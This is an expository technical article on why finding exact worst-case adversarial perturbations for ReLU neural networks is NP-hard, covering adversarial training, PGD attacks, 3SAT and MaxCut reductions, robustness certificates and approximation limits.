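# The computational hardness of finding worst-case adversarial perturbations

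## What does an attack have to compute to find the worst perturbation?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong even though it differs very little from one the model handles correctly. In the usual example, an attacker shifts every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier gives the image a different label. Adversarial training, a widely used defence, searches for the small change to each training input that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed input. The computational hardness of finding worst-case perturbations concerns how much work that search takes when it has to be exact, and how much a fast, inexact search can miss.

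### The min-max objective

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and returns $K$ scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A ReLU network computes these scores with a chain of affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a vector), and between maps it applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ to every coordinate $z$. A ReLU is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes its value through unchanged. As long as no ReLU switches between on and off, the network is a single affine function. The input space therefore divides into linear regions, and the scores are piecewise linear in $x$.

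The margin function of a wrong class $j$ is its score minus the score of the right class $y$, or $m_j(x) = f_j(x) - f_y(x)$. The network misclassifies $x$ when some margin is positive. Training works with a smoother quantity, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores only through the margins:

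$$L(\theta, x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{m_j(x)}\Big).$$

What remains is to say what the attacker may do. The threat set $S$ contains the perturbations $\delta$ open to the attacker, most often all those that change no coordinate by more than a radius $\varepsilon$ (the $\ell_\infty$ ball). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem over these ingredients:

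$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, which must find the perturbation with the highest loss while the weights are held fixed. The outer minimization is training, which chooses weights to keep this worst loss low on average.

As Mądry and colleagues point out, a small inner maximum guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the network, because the maximum covers all of them. Cross-entropy loss exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, whenever the margin is positive, so an input whose inner maximum is below 0.69 has no adversarial example in the threat set. This guarantee requires the true maximum, because a low loss at the perturbation a search returns doesn't rule out a high loss at another.

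### Three versions of the attacker's problem

"Find the worst perturbation" can mean several things, and the literature moves between them freely.

- The decision version is a yes-or-no question: does the threat set contain any $\delta$ for which the network misclassifies $x + \delta$?
- The maximum-loss version asks for the value of $\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ and a perturbation that attains it. Adversarial training needs this one.
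- The minimum-distortion version drops the fixed radius and asks for the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) call an attack exact if it finds an optimal solution or, for the decision version of the problem, if it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. They call any other attack heuristic.

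Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that binary search links the decision version to minimum distortion. An adversarial example within radius $\varepsilon$ also lies within every larger radius, so as the radius grows, the answer to the decision question changes from no to yes exactly once, at the minimum distortion. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the search tests radius 0.5, keeps the half of the interval that contains the change, tests the middle of that half, and so on. Ten tests find the minimum distortion to within a thousandth. For images with 256 brightness levels, only 255 nonzero distances are possible, so eight tests find it exactly. Conversely, comparing the minimum distortion with $\varepsilon$ answers the decision question. A fast exact algorithm for either problem therefore gives one for the other.

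A similar method works for the maximum loss. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) poses the decision question of whether some allowed perturbation gives a loss of at least $b$. One call to an exact maximizer answers this question. Conversely, answering it repeatedly in a binary search over $b$ recovers the maximum value. With more than two classes, however, the cross-entropy loss does not always determine whether the network is wrong. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and $\log 10$, about 2.30, is compatible with either a right or a wrong answer.

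Margins remove the ambiguity. Two maximizations can trade places, so

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\, \max_{j \neq y}\, m_j(x+\delta) \;=\; \max_{j \neq y}\, \max_{\delta \in S}\, m_j(x+\delta).$$

A $K$-class problem thus splits into $K-1$ separate margin maximizations, nine for a classifier of handwritten digits, and an adversarial example exists exactly when at least one of the maxima is positive. Each margin is the difference of two scores, so a ReLU network with a single output can compute it. The difficulty doesn't come from the number of classes, since there are at most $K-1$ problems to solve. There are often fewer, because Tjeng and colleagues drop a class once they can prove that it never gets the top score anywhere in the threat set.

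The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the obvious exact method, which is to fix each of the $n$ ReLUs as on or off, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for every combination. Standard solvers handle each linear problem quickly, but in the worst case there are $2^n$ of them. Only unstable ReLUs, which are on for some perturbations in the threat set and off for others, need both cases, but 300 of them give about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Reluplex, an early exact solver, postpones these case splits and first tries to solve the linear part alone. It could still take several hours to find the minimum distortion for one input of a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

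### Projected gradient ascent, and bounds from two sides

Training has to attack every input again each time it passes through the data, so hours per input are out of the question. The standard substitute is projected gradient ascent, which the field abbreviates as PGD (the D is for descent, on the negative of the loss). It starts from some $\delta^0$ in the threat set, often a random one, and repeats the update

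$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the direction in which each coordinate should move to raise the loss locally. Taking the sign discards the magnitude, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_S$ then maps the result to the nearest point of the threat set, which for the $\ell_\infty$ ball means clipping each coordinate to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from $\delta = 0$. One step of PGD takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step, and forty steps take forty times that. The method needs little computation, but it can stop at a local maximum of the loss.

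Whatever perturbation $\hat\delta$ an attack returns, it is one member of the threat set, and the loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the inner maximum. More steps and more restarts may raise the bound, but no number of failed attempts turns it into an upper bound, which takes an argument about every perturbation at once. One way to get such an argument is to replace the set of outputs that the perturbations can produce with a larger set of simpler shape, and to maximize over that. If even the larger set contains no output with a positive margin, the result is a certificate: a proof that no perturbation in the threat set changes the network's answer. Writing $U$ for an upper bound on the loss obtained this way,

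$$L(\theta, x + \hat\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; U.$$

A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at $x$, while a failed one leaves the matter open. A failed certification leaves it open too, since the enlarged set may contain outputs that no real perturbation produces. (For minimum distortion the directions reverse: an attack gives an upper bound on the distance and a certificate gives a lower one.)

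Tjeng and colleagues sort training methods by the same inequality. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and adversarial training minimizes a lower bound. The lower bound can fall either because the network has become more robust or because the attack used in training now does badly on it.

### P, NP and what "hard" means

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the problem. For an attack, the size is the number of bits needed to write down the weights, the input, its label and the radius. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. The case-by-case search over $2^n$ ReLU patterns does not run in polynomial time.

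P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class in which every yes-answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long time, but checking a completed grid takes seconds. coNP is the class in which every no-answer has a short, checkable proof.

The textbook NP problem is 3SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses have to hold together. An example is

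$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } c \text{ or } d).$$

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Setting $a$ and $c$ to true works here, and this is easy to check. Finding such an assignment is harder, because 100 variables allow about $10^{30}$ combinations.

A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answer. If 3SAT reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B can also solve 3SAT quickly, because we can translate the formula into an instance of B and run the algorithm on it. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Every problem in NP reduces to 3SAT, so a reduction from 3SAT is enough to prove a problem NP-hard.

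The decision version of the attack belongs to NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi prove that the problem is also NP-hard, by a reduction from 3SAT to networks that compute Boolean formulas. Its complement, proving that no adversarial example exists, is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds that checking that a property holds on every input of a ReLU network is also coNP-complete, even when the network is only four units wide. The minimum-distortion version is at least as hard as the decision version, since solving it also solves the decision version. With two classes, the maximum-loss version is at least as hard too, because the highest loss exceeds $\log 2$ exactly when some allowed perturbation makes the margin positive. With more classes, the highest loss doesn't always determine whether such a perturbation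 exists. It does always determine whether any perturbation reaches a loss of $b$, and *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* uses this to show that maximizing the loss is NP-hard for a large class of ReLU networks.

These hardness results matter only if P and NP differ. Most computer scientists believe they do, as Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026), but the question is still open. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables for some constant $c > 0$. The proof in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is formalized in the proof language Lean. The new running times are still far from polynomial, so 3SAT, which is NP-complete,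 still has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithms also don't carry over to NP problems in general, because translating another problem into 3SAT can add too many variables, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help on practical inputs either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

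### Hard in the worst case

If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time attack gives a wrong answer on some instances, where an instance consists of a network, an input and a radius. There must be infinitely many such instances, because a lookup table could correct any finite number of them. But they may be a vanishing fraction of all instances, and the theorem does not identify them. The theorem also describes how computation grows across an infinite family of networks, so it has no direct implications for any single trained network.

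Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they choose the networks in their proof to suit the reduction, without asking how likely such networks are to arise in practice. They note that average-case results would need assumptions about the training distribution. Fortnow makes the general point in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P and NP could differ while solvers work well on the problems people care about. Tjeng and colleagues provide some evidence of this for adversarial perturbations. Their exact solver handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, partly because a large fraction of these ReLUs were stable over the threat set.

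For adversarial training, then, what counts is the gap that its fast attack leaves on the networks it actually meets. For any weights $\theta$, the objective splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]}_{\text{true objective}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y)\big]}_{\text{loss under the attack}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y)\big]}_{\text{what the attack missed}}.$$

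Mądry and colleagues argue from experiments that PGD solves the inner problem well in practice, though they grant that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist. Training measures and lowers only the loss on the perturbations the attack finds. If the worst-case loss is much higher, a network can finish with a low training loss and still have adversarial examples that a slower attack would find.

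## Why is finding the exact worst perturbation NP-hard?

Most NP-hardness proofs for finding the exact worst perturbation reduce from 3SAT. Reducing from a graph problem gives a shorter proof, with a network small enough to check by hand.

### The cut network

A graph consists of $n$ points, called vertices, and edges that each join two vertices. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. We write $\mathrm{MaxCut}(G)$ for the size of the largest cut of a graph $G$. Deciding whether $G$ has a cut of at least $k$ edges is NP-hard.

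Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network with one hidden layer that measures cuts. Each vertex $i$ has an input coordinate $x_i$, and each edge has two ReLUs:

$$g(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\big) = \sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} |x_i - x_j|.$$

At most one of the two ReLUs for each edge is active, and it outputs the distance between the edge's two coordinates. The inputs range over the box $[0,1]^n$, which is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $1/2$ around $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$.

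Every coordinate of a corner of the box is 0 or 1, so each corner divides the vertices into two groups. An edge adds 1 to $g$ if its ends lie in different groups and 0 otherwise. The value of $g$ at a corner is therefore the size of a cut, and the largest value over all corners is $\mathrm{MaxCut}(G)$. We still need to show that no other point of the box gives a larger value.

Hold every coordinate except $x_i$ fixed, and write $h(x_i)$ for what is left of $g$. This $h$ is a constant plus a sum of terms $|x_i - x_j|$, so it is convex: between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line that connects them. For every $t$ between 0 and 1,

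$$h(t) \;\le\; (1-t)\,h(0) + t\,h(1) \;\le\; \max\{h(0), h(1)\}.$$

Moving $x_i$ to the better of its two endpoints therefore never lowers $g$. Doing this for each coordinate in turn leads, after $n$ moves, from any point of the box to a corner where $g$ is at least as large. Hence

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} g(x) = \mathrm{MaxCut}(G).$$

We can turn this into an attack problem with a two-class classifier. The wrong class has score $g(x)$ and the right class has constant score $k - 1/2$, for a whole number $k \ge 1$. At the centre of the box all coordinates are equal, so $g$ is 0 and the classifier is right. An adversarial example within radius $1/2$ exists exactly when $g$ exceeds $k - 1/2$ somewhere in the box. Since the maximum of $g$ is a whole number, this happens exactly when $G$ has a cut of at least $k$ edges. The network has two ReLUs per edge, and its weights are all 1, $-1$ or 0 apart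 from the constant $k - 1/2$, so writing it down takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time exact attack would therefore decide the cut problem in polynomial time, so the attack is NP-hard.

The smallest interesting case is a triangle, which has three vertices and three edges, so the network has 3 inputs and 6 ReLUs. The corners $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ cut no edges. Each of the other six corners separates one vertex from the other two and cuts two edges, so the maximum is 2. The classifier is therefore robust over the whole box with a threshold of 2.5, but not with a threshold of 1.5, for which $(1,0,0)$ is an adversarial example.

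Here the rounding argument can start at $(0.5, 0.2, 0.9)$, where the network returns $0.3 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.4$. Moving the first coordinate to 0 raises the output to 1.8, and moving the second to 1 raises it to 2. The third coordinate can then move to either 0 or 1 without changing the output.

The problem is hard because the box has $2^n$ corners and the walk can end at a poor one, not because of the fractional points, which can be rounded quickly. For example, in a square with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, the corner $(1,1,0,0)$ cuts two edges, and switching any single vertex to the other group still cuts only two. The corner $(1,0,1,0)$ cuts all four. The function $g$ is convex, so it is easy to minimize, but an attacker has to maximize it.

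### The reduction from 3SAT

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced the exact solver Reluplex to check networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. An appendix to their paper, *Reluplex*, gives the reduction that most later papers cite and explains why any such solver should be expected to run slowly in the worst case. Their problem is more general than finding an attack. It is to decide whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and on its outputs.

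They encode a formula with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Suppose for the moment that the inputs can take only these two values. A negated variable is then $1 - x$, which needs no ReLU. A clause with the literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ (a literal is a variable or its negation) becomes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

If all three literals are false, the ReLU's input is 1 and $y$ is 0. If exactly one is true, the input is 0 and $y$ is 1. If two or three are true, the input is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and $y$ is still 1. An affine map could not do this, because its output would change again with the second true literal. The last unit sums the $y$ values of all $m$ clauses, and an output constraint requires the total to be $m$.

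The formula $(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c)$ and $(\text{not } a \text{ or } c \text{ or } d)$ gives

$$y_1 + y_2 = \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)\big) + \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - c - d)\big).$$

If $a$ and $c$ are 1 and the others are 0, both ReLUs receive 0 and the total is 2, as it should be for a satisfying assignment.

Actual inputs can be fractional, and this breaks the encoding. If every variable is $1/2$, the literals of every clause add up to $3/2$, so every clause counts as true, even in a formula that no assignment satisfies. The network therefore needs an extra part that forces each input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues chose a small $\epsilon$, computed

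$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

for each input, and required the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. They stated that only inputs within $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1 pass this test. If that were so, a false clause would add at most $3\epsilon$ to the total, and for $\epsilon < 1/(m+3)$ a required total of at least $m(1-\epsilon)$ would still tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

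Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this statement is wrong. The input $2\epsilon$ gives 0 and so passes the test. Every input between 0 and 1 gives a value between 0 and $\epsilon$, so the test excludes none of them. The point with $1/2$ in every coordinate therefore meets all the constraints, and the reduction as published answers yes for every formula.

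The theorem is still true, and the repair is small. Sälzer and Lange replace the test with the requirement

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 = |x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12 = 0,$$

which holds only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Katz and colleagues also repaired the construction themselves, in a different way, in an extended version of their paper. Both constructions contain hidden units that pass a value on unchanged, which a pure ReLU network doesn't have. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the standard way round this: since $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, two ReLUs with opposite output weights do the same job.

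Sälzer and Lange also found that the whole construction fits into one hidden layer with one output, a result that goes back to their earlier paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Writing $q_{j1}, q_{j2}, q_{j3}$ for the literals of clause $j$, they use

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - \tfrac12| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_{j1} - q_{j2} - q_{j3}).$$

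On the box $[0,1]^n$, the sum on the left is at most $n/2$, and only corners reach that value. At a corner, the sum on the right subtracts a positive amount if any clause is false. So the output can equal $n/2$ if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The example formula has four variables and two clauses, so its network needs $2 \cdot 4 + 2 = 10$ ReLUs and the target output is 2. The point where every coordinate is $1/2$, which wrongly passed the original test, gives an output of 0.

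### From output constraints to attacks

A hardness proof for networks under arbitrary input and output constraints doesn't automatically cover finding an adversarial perturbation, which is a special case. In that case, the clean input is fixed and correctly classified, the perturbed input must lie in a ball around it, and the only condition on the output is that the classification changes.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* makes the step for the inner maximization over a box, and takes the result as a reason to prefer smooth activation functions to ReLUs. The proof is only a few lines long. It cites the reduction of Katz and colleagues and appeals to a suitable scaling of the weights and the box, without spelling out how several output constraints become a single loss value. The cut network fills this in. With two classes the cross-entropy loss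 increases with the margin, so its maximum over the box is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\mathrm{MaxCut}(G) - k + 1/2}\big).$$

An algorithm that computed this number accurately enough would reveal the size of the largest cut.

Marro and Lombardi prove the result for adversarial attacks proper, again from 3SAT. Their clean input is the point $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$ and the radius is $1/2$. Instead of forcing the inputs to the corners, they round them, so that a coordinate above $1/2$ counts as true and any other coordinate counts as false. Rounding requires a jump, and a ReLU network is continuous. But stored inputs have finite precision, so there is a gap between neighbouring values, and the jump can take place inside the gap. If distinct values differ by at least $\mu$, then

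$$\mathrm{step}(z) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \mu)}{\mu}$$

is 0 for $z \le 0$ and 1 for $z \ge \mu$, and no input falls in between. Their network applies this function to each $x_i - 1/2$ and evaluates the formula on the results. It answers 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, with one exception: at the clean input itself it always answers 0. An adversarial example is then any other point in the ball that rounds to a satisfying assignment.

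Rounding also makes the proof work for other norms. Marro and Lombardi need only a point on the correct side of $1/2$ in every coordinate, rather than a corner of the box, which the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $1/2$ doesn't reach. With $n$ variables, setting each coordinate to $1/2 + 1/(2\sqrt{n})$ or $1/2 - 1/(2\sqrt{n})$ gives such a point inside the ball, and the same idea works for every $\ell_p$ norm. The proof holds whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class or any wrong class. However, the construction needs large weights. If the inputs are multiples of $1/256$, the step function multiplies by 256, and finer inputs need larger factors.

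Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, cover all these norms with a single hidden layer and no rounding. They give each edge of the graph an integer weight $w_{ij}$, which may be negative, and ask whether

$$\varphi(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|$$

is positive for any $x$ at all. With negative weights $\varphi$ is no longer convex, so moving one coordinate at a time to an endpoint may lower it. Sorting the coordinates works instead. Let $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ be the sorted values, and let $S_r$ be the $n - r$ vertices that come after position $r$ in this order. The distance between two coordinates is the sum of the gaps that lie between them, so

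$$\varphi(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{n-1} \big(x_{(r+1)} - x_{(r)}\big)\, w(S_r),$$

where $w(S_r)$ is the total weight of the edges that connect $S_r$ to the remaining vertices. The gaps are never negative. If $\varphi(x)$ is positive, some cut must therefore have positive total weight. Conversely, a cut with positive weight makes $\varphi$ positive at the corresponding corner. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a graph has such a cut is NP-complete, and the hardness of the network problem follows.

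This network satisfies $\varphi(\lambda x) = \lambda \varphi(x)$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$, so if it is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Suitable biases can move the origin to any input. The problem is therefore hard for every threat set that contains a ball, whatever the ball's radius or norm. Froese and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer, not from the shape of the input set.

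### A short proof of vulnerability

These reductions give a lower bound on the problem's difficulty. For the upper bound, membership in NP, Katz and colleagues argue that running the network once is enough to check a proposed input. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument too. The proposed input must be short enough to write down, but inputs are real numbers, and the argument doesn't rule out a network whose only adversarial examples need exponentially many digits. Marro and Lombardi avoid this problem by assuming inputs of fixed precision, which is realistic for images and floating-point numbers.

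For real-valued inputs in a box, Sälzer and Lange use a different kind of proof. Instead of an input, it records for each ReLU whether it is on or off, which takes one bit per ReLU. (In a classifier with several classes, the proof also names the wrong class.) Once the pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear is left:

- For a ReLU recorded as on, require that its argument $z$ satisfy $z \ge 0$, and let its output be $z$.
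- For a ReLU recorded as off, require $z \le 0$, and let its output be 0.

Every value inside the network is now an affine function of the perturbation, and so is the margin. The box adds two more inequalities per coordinate. Finding the largest margin under these conditions is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. If the largest margin is positive, the pattern proves that an adversarial example exists. Conversely, every adversarial example produces a pattern that passes the check.

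In the triangle, the ordering $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge x_3$ turns on the ReLUs for $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_3$ and $x_1 - x_3$ and turns off the other three, so the network computes $2(x_1 - x_3)$. The linear program sets $x_1$ to 1 and $x_3$ to 0, which gives an output of 2. This exceeds the threshold of 1.5 by a margin of 0.5, so the six bits that record which ReLUs are on are enough to prove that the classifier is vulnerable.

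The same argument repairs the proof that Katz and colleagues intended. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one with only polynomially many digits. So if the box contains an adversarial example, it contains one with polynomially many digits. This argument does not cover the $\ell_2$ ball, because linear inequalities cannot describe its curved boundary. For the ball, Marro and Lombardi's assumption of fixed precision gives membership in NP.

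In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) describes arguments of this kind as the simplest case of a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985 about the arithmetic of real addition. Wurm also shows that if the attacker perturbs the weights instead of the input, unknown weights multiply unknown activations, and the problem becomes complete for the existential theory of the reals. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

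Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is therefore NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. (Marro and Lombardi showed that choosing weights that make a network robust is harder still, unless some widely believed conjectures are false.) *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) extends coNP-completeness to several other definitions of robustness under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, including one that limits how fast the output may change as the input changes.

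Deciding whether a network is vulnerable is in NP, so every vulnerable network has a short proof of its vulnerability, even if finding that proof takes very long. Deciding whether a network is robust is in coNP, and a robust network may have no short proof of robustness. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, no proof format gives every robust network a proof of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time. One sentence was enough for the triangle at threshold 2.5, but few expect such short proofs to exist for large graphs in general.

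### What the proofs need

All the constructions so far use a growing number of inputs, one for every variable or vertex. With few inputs, a shallow network doesn't have enough linear regions to encode a hard problem. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers (counting the output layer) and at most $n$ ReLUs in each hidden layer. Such a network has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear regions. An algorithm can go through them one at a time, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the network if $d$ and $\ell$ stay fixed. For three inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, the bound is on the order of a million regions.

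However, the same paper proves that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even when the input is one-dimensional, provided the number of layers can grow. This is consistent with the bound on the number of regions, which for $d = 1$ is $n^{\ell-1}$ and so still grows exponentially with depth.

So the proofs require many inputs or many layers, but not both. They also work at a small radius. In the cut network, if the box has radius $\varepsilon$ around any input $z$ and biases replace $x$ by $x - z$, the maximum becomes $2\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{MaxCut}(G)$. The largest cut therefore still determines the answer at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a common choice for images, as long as the threshold shrinks by the same factor as the maximum.

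Hardness also doesn't require unusual weights. Sälzer and Lange prove it for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, $-c$, $0$ and $d$, where $c$ and $d$ can be any positive rational numbers. Their construction has eight layers and two inputs per variable, one for the variable and one for its negation. In a separate result, they limit every unit to two incoming connections. The proofs do need the freedom to choose where each weight goes, because the arrangement encodes the graph or the formula. Soltanalian's main construction, a 3SAT network with four ReLUs per clause, tests whether hardness depends on the weights being exactly right.

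Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness even when every ReLU has only one incoming connection, but this result does not show that attacking such a network is hard. Each ReLU in their network acts on a single input coordinate, and the hardness comes from imposing $m + 1$ conditions on the outputs at once: one for each clause, and one to force the inputs to be 0 or 1. An attacker has only one margin to raise, and a single margin computed from those outputs is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so the attacker could maximize it one coordinate at a time. An attack on a network with one hidden layer can be hard only if some ReLUs combine several coordinates, as the ReLUs applied to $x_i - x_j$ do in the cut network.

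The proofs also assume that the attack must find the exact maximum. In the triangle, the thresholds 1.5 and 2.5 are well below and above the maximum. But in a graph whose largest cut has 10,000 edges, an exact attack must distinguish 10,000 from 9,999, a difference of 0.01%. The argument above doesn't show whether a polynomial-time attack could come within, say, 10% of the maximum.

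## Can a polynomial-time algorithm get close to the worst perturbation?

Whether a polynomial-time attack can get close to the worst perturbation depends on the quantity it has to approximate. It can always come within about 12% of the cut network's maximum output. But if a threshold turns that network into a classifier, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee even 1% of the largest positive margin, unless P = NP.

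### Ratios and additive errors

An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and has a proven limit on its error that holds for every instance. Each version of the attacker's problem has its own kind of limit.

- A ratio $\alpha$ on the margin: whenever the largest margin is positive, the attack returns a perturbation with at least $1/\alpha$ of it.
- A ratio $\alpha$ on the distortion: the attack returns a misclassified input at most $\alpha$ times as far away as the nearest one.
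- An additive error $\eta$ on the loss: the loss at the returned perturbation is at most $\eta$ below the maximum.

An approximation ratio for the margin depends on the classifier's threshold. In the triangle network, the point $(0.5, 0.2, 0.9)$ gives an output of 1.4, which is 70% of the maximum of 2. With a threshold of 1.5, its margin is $-0.1$, while the largest margin is $0.5$. Additive error avoids this problem but depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by 10 makes every error in the margin ten times larger, even though the classifier's answers and its minimum distortion stay the same.

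A large error in margin can also be a small error in loss. With two classes, the loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^m)$, which is close to $m$ for large positive margins and close to 0 for very negative ones. If the maximum margin is $-5$ and an attack finds $-10$, it falls short by 5 in margin but by less than 0.007 in loss.

Approximating the minimum distortion is equally hard for attacks and certificates. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that dividing an upper bound within a factor $\alpha$ of the true distance by $\alpha$ gives a lower bound within the same factor. Multiplying such a lower bound by $\alpha$ likewise gives an upper bound.

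### Cut networks and quadratic classifiers

The maximum of the cut network is $\mathrm{MaxCut}(G)$. Putting each vertex on a random side cuts each edge with probability 1/2, so on average this achieves at least half the maximum. Goemans and Williamson raised the ratio to 0.878 in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995). They gave each vertex a unit vector $v_i$ instead of a side and maximized

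$$\sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} \frac{1 - v_i \cdot v_j}{2}.$$

This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard algorithms solve to any accuracy in polynomial time. A cut is the special case in which every vector is either $v$ or $-v$, so the optimum is at least $\mathrm{MaxCut}(G)$. To recover a cut, the algorithm draws a random hyperplane through the origin and groups the vertices by the side on which their vectors fall. If the vectors at an edge's two endpoints form an angle $\theta$, the hyperplane separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$. This probability is at least 0.878 times $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$, the edge's term in the objective, for every angle, so the expected size of the cut is at least $0.878 \cdot \mathrm{MaxCut}(G)$.

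In the triangle, the best vectors lie 120 degrees apart, and each edge contributes 3/4, for a total of 2.25. A random hyperplane separates one vertex from the other two, which gives the true maximum of 2. The total of 2.25 is also an upper bound on the maximum, so it certifies that the classifier with threshold 2.5 is robust.

Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001), using a reduction by Trevisan and colleagues, that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio above 16/17, about 0.941, unless P = NP. The result also limits additive error. If the network's output is divided by the number of edges, it lies between 0 and 1. Every graph has a cut with at least half its edges, so an additive error below 1/34 would give a ratio above 16/17. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee an error below 1/34, about 3% of the output range.

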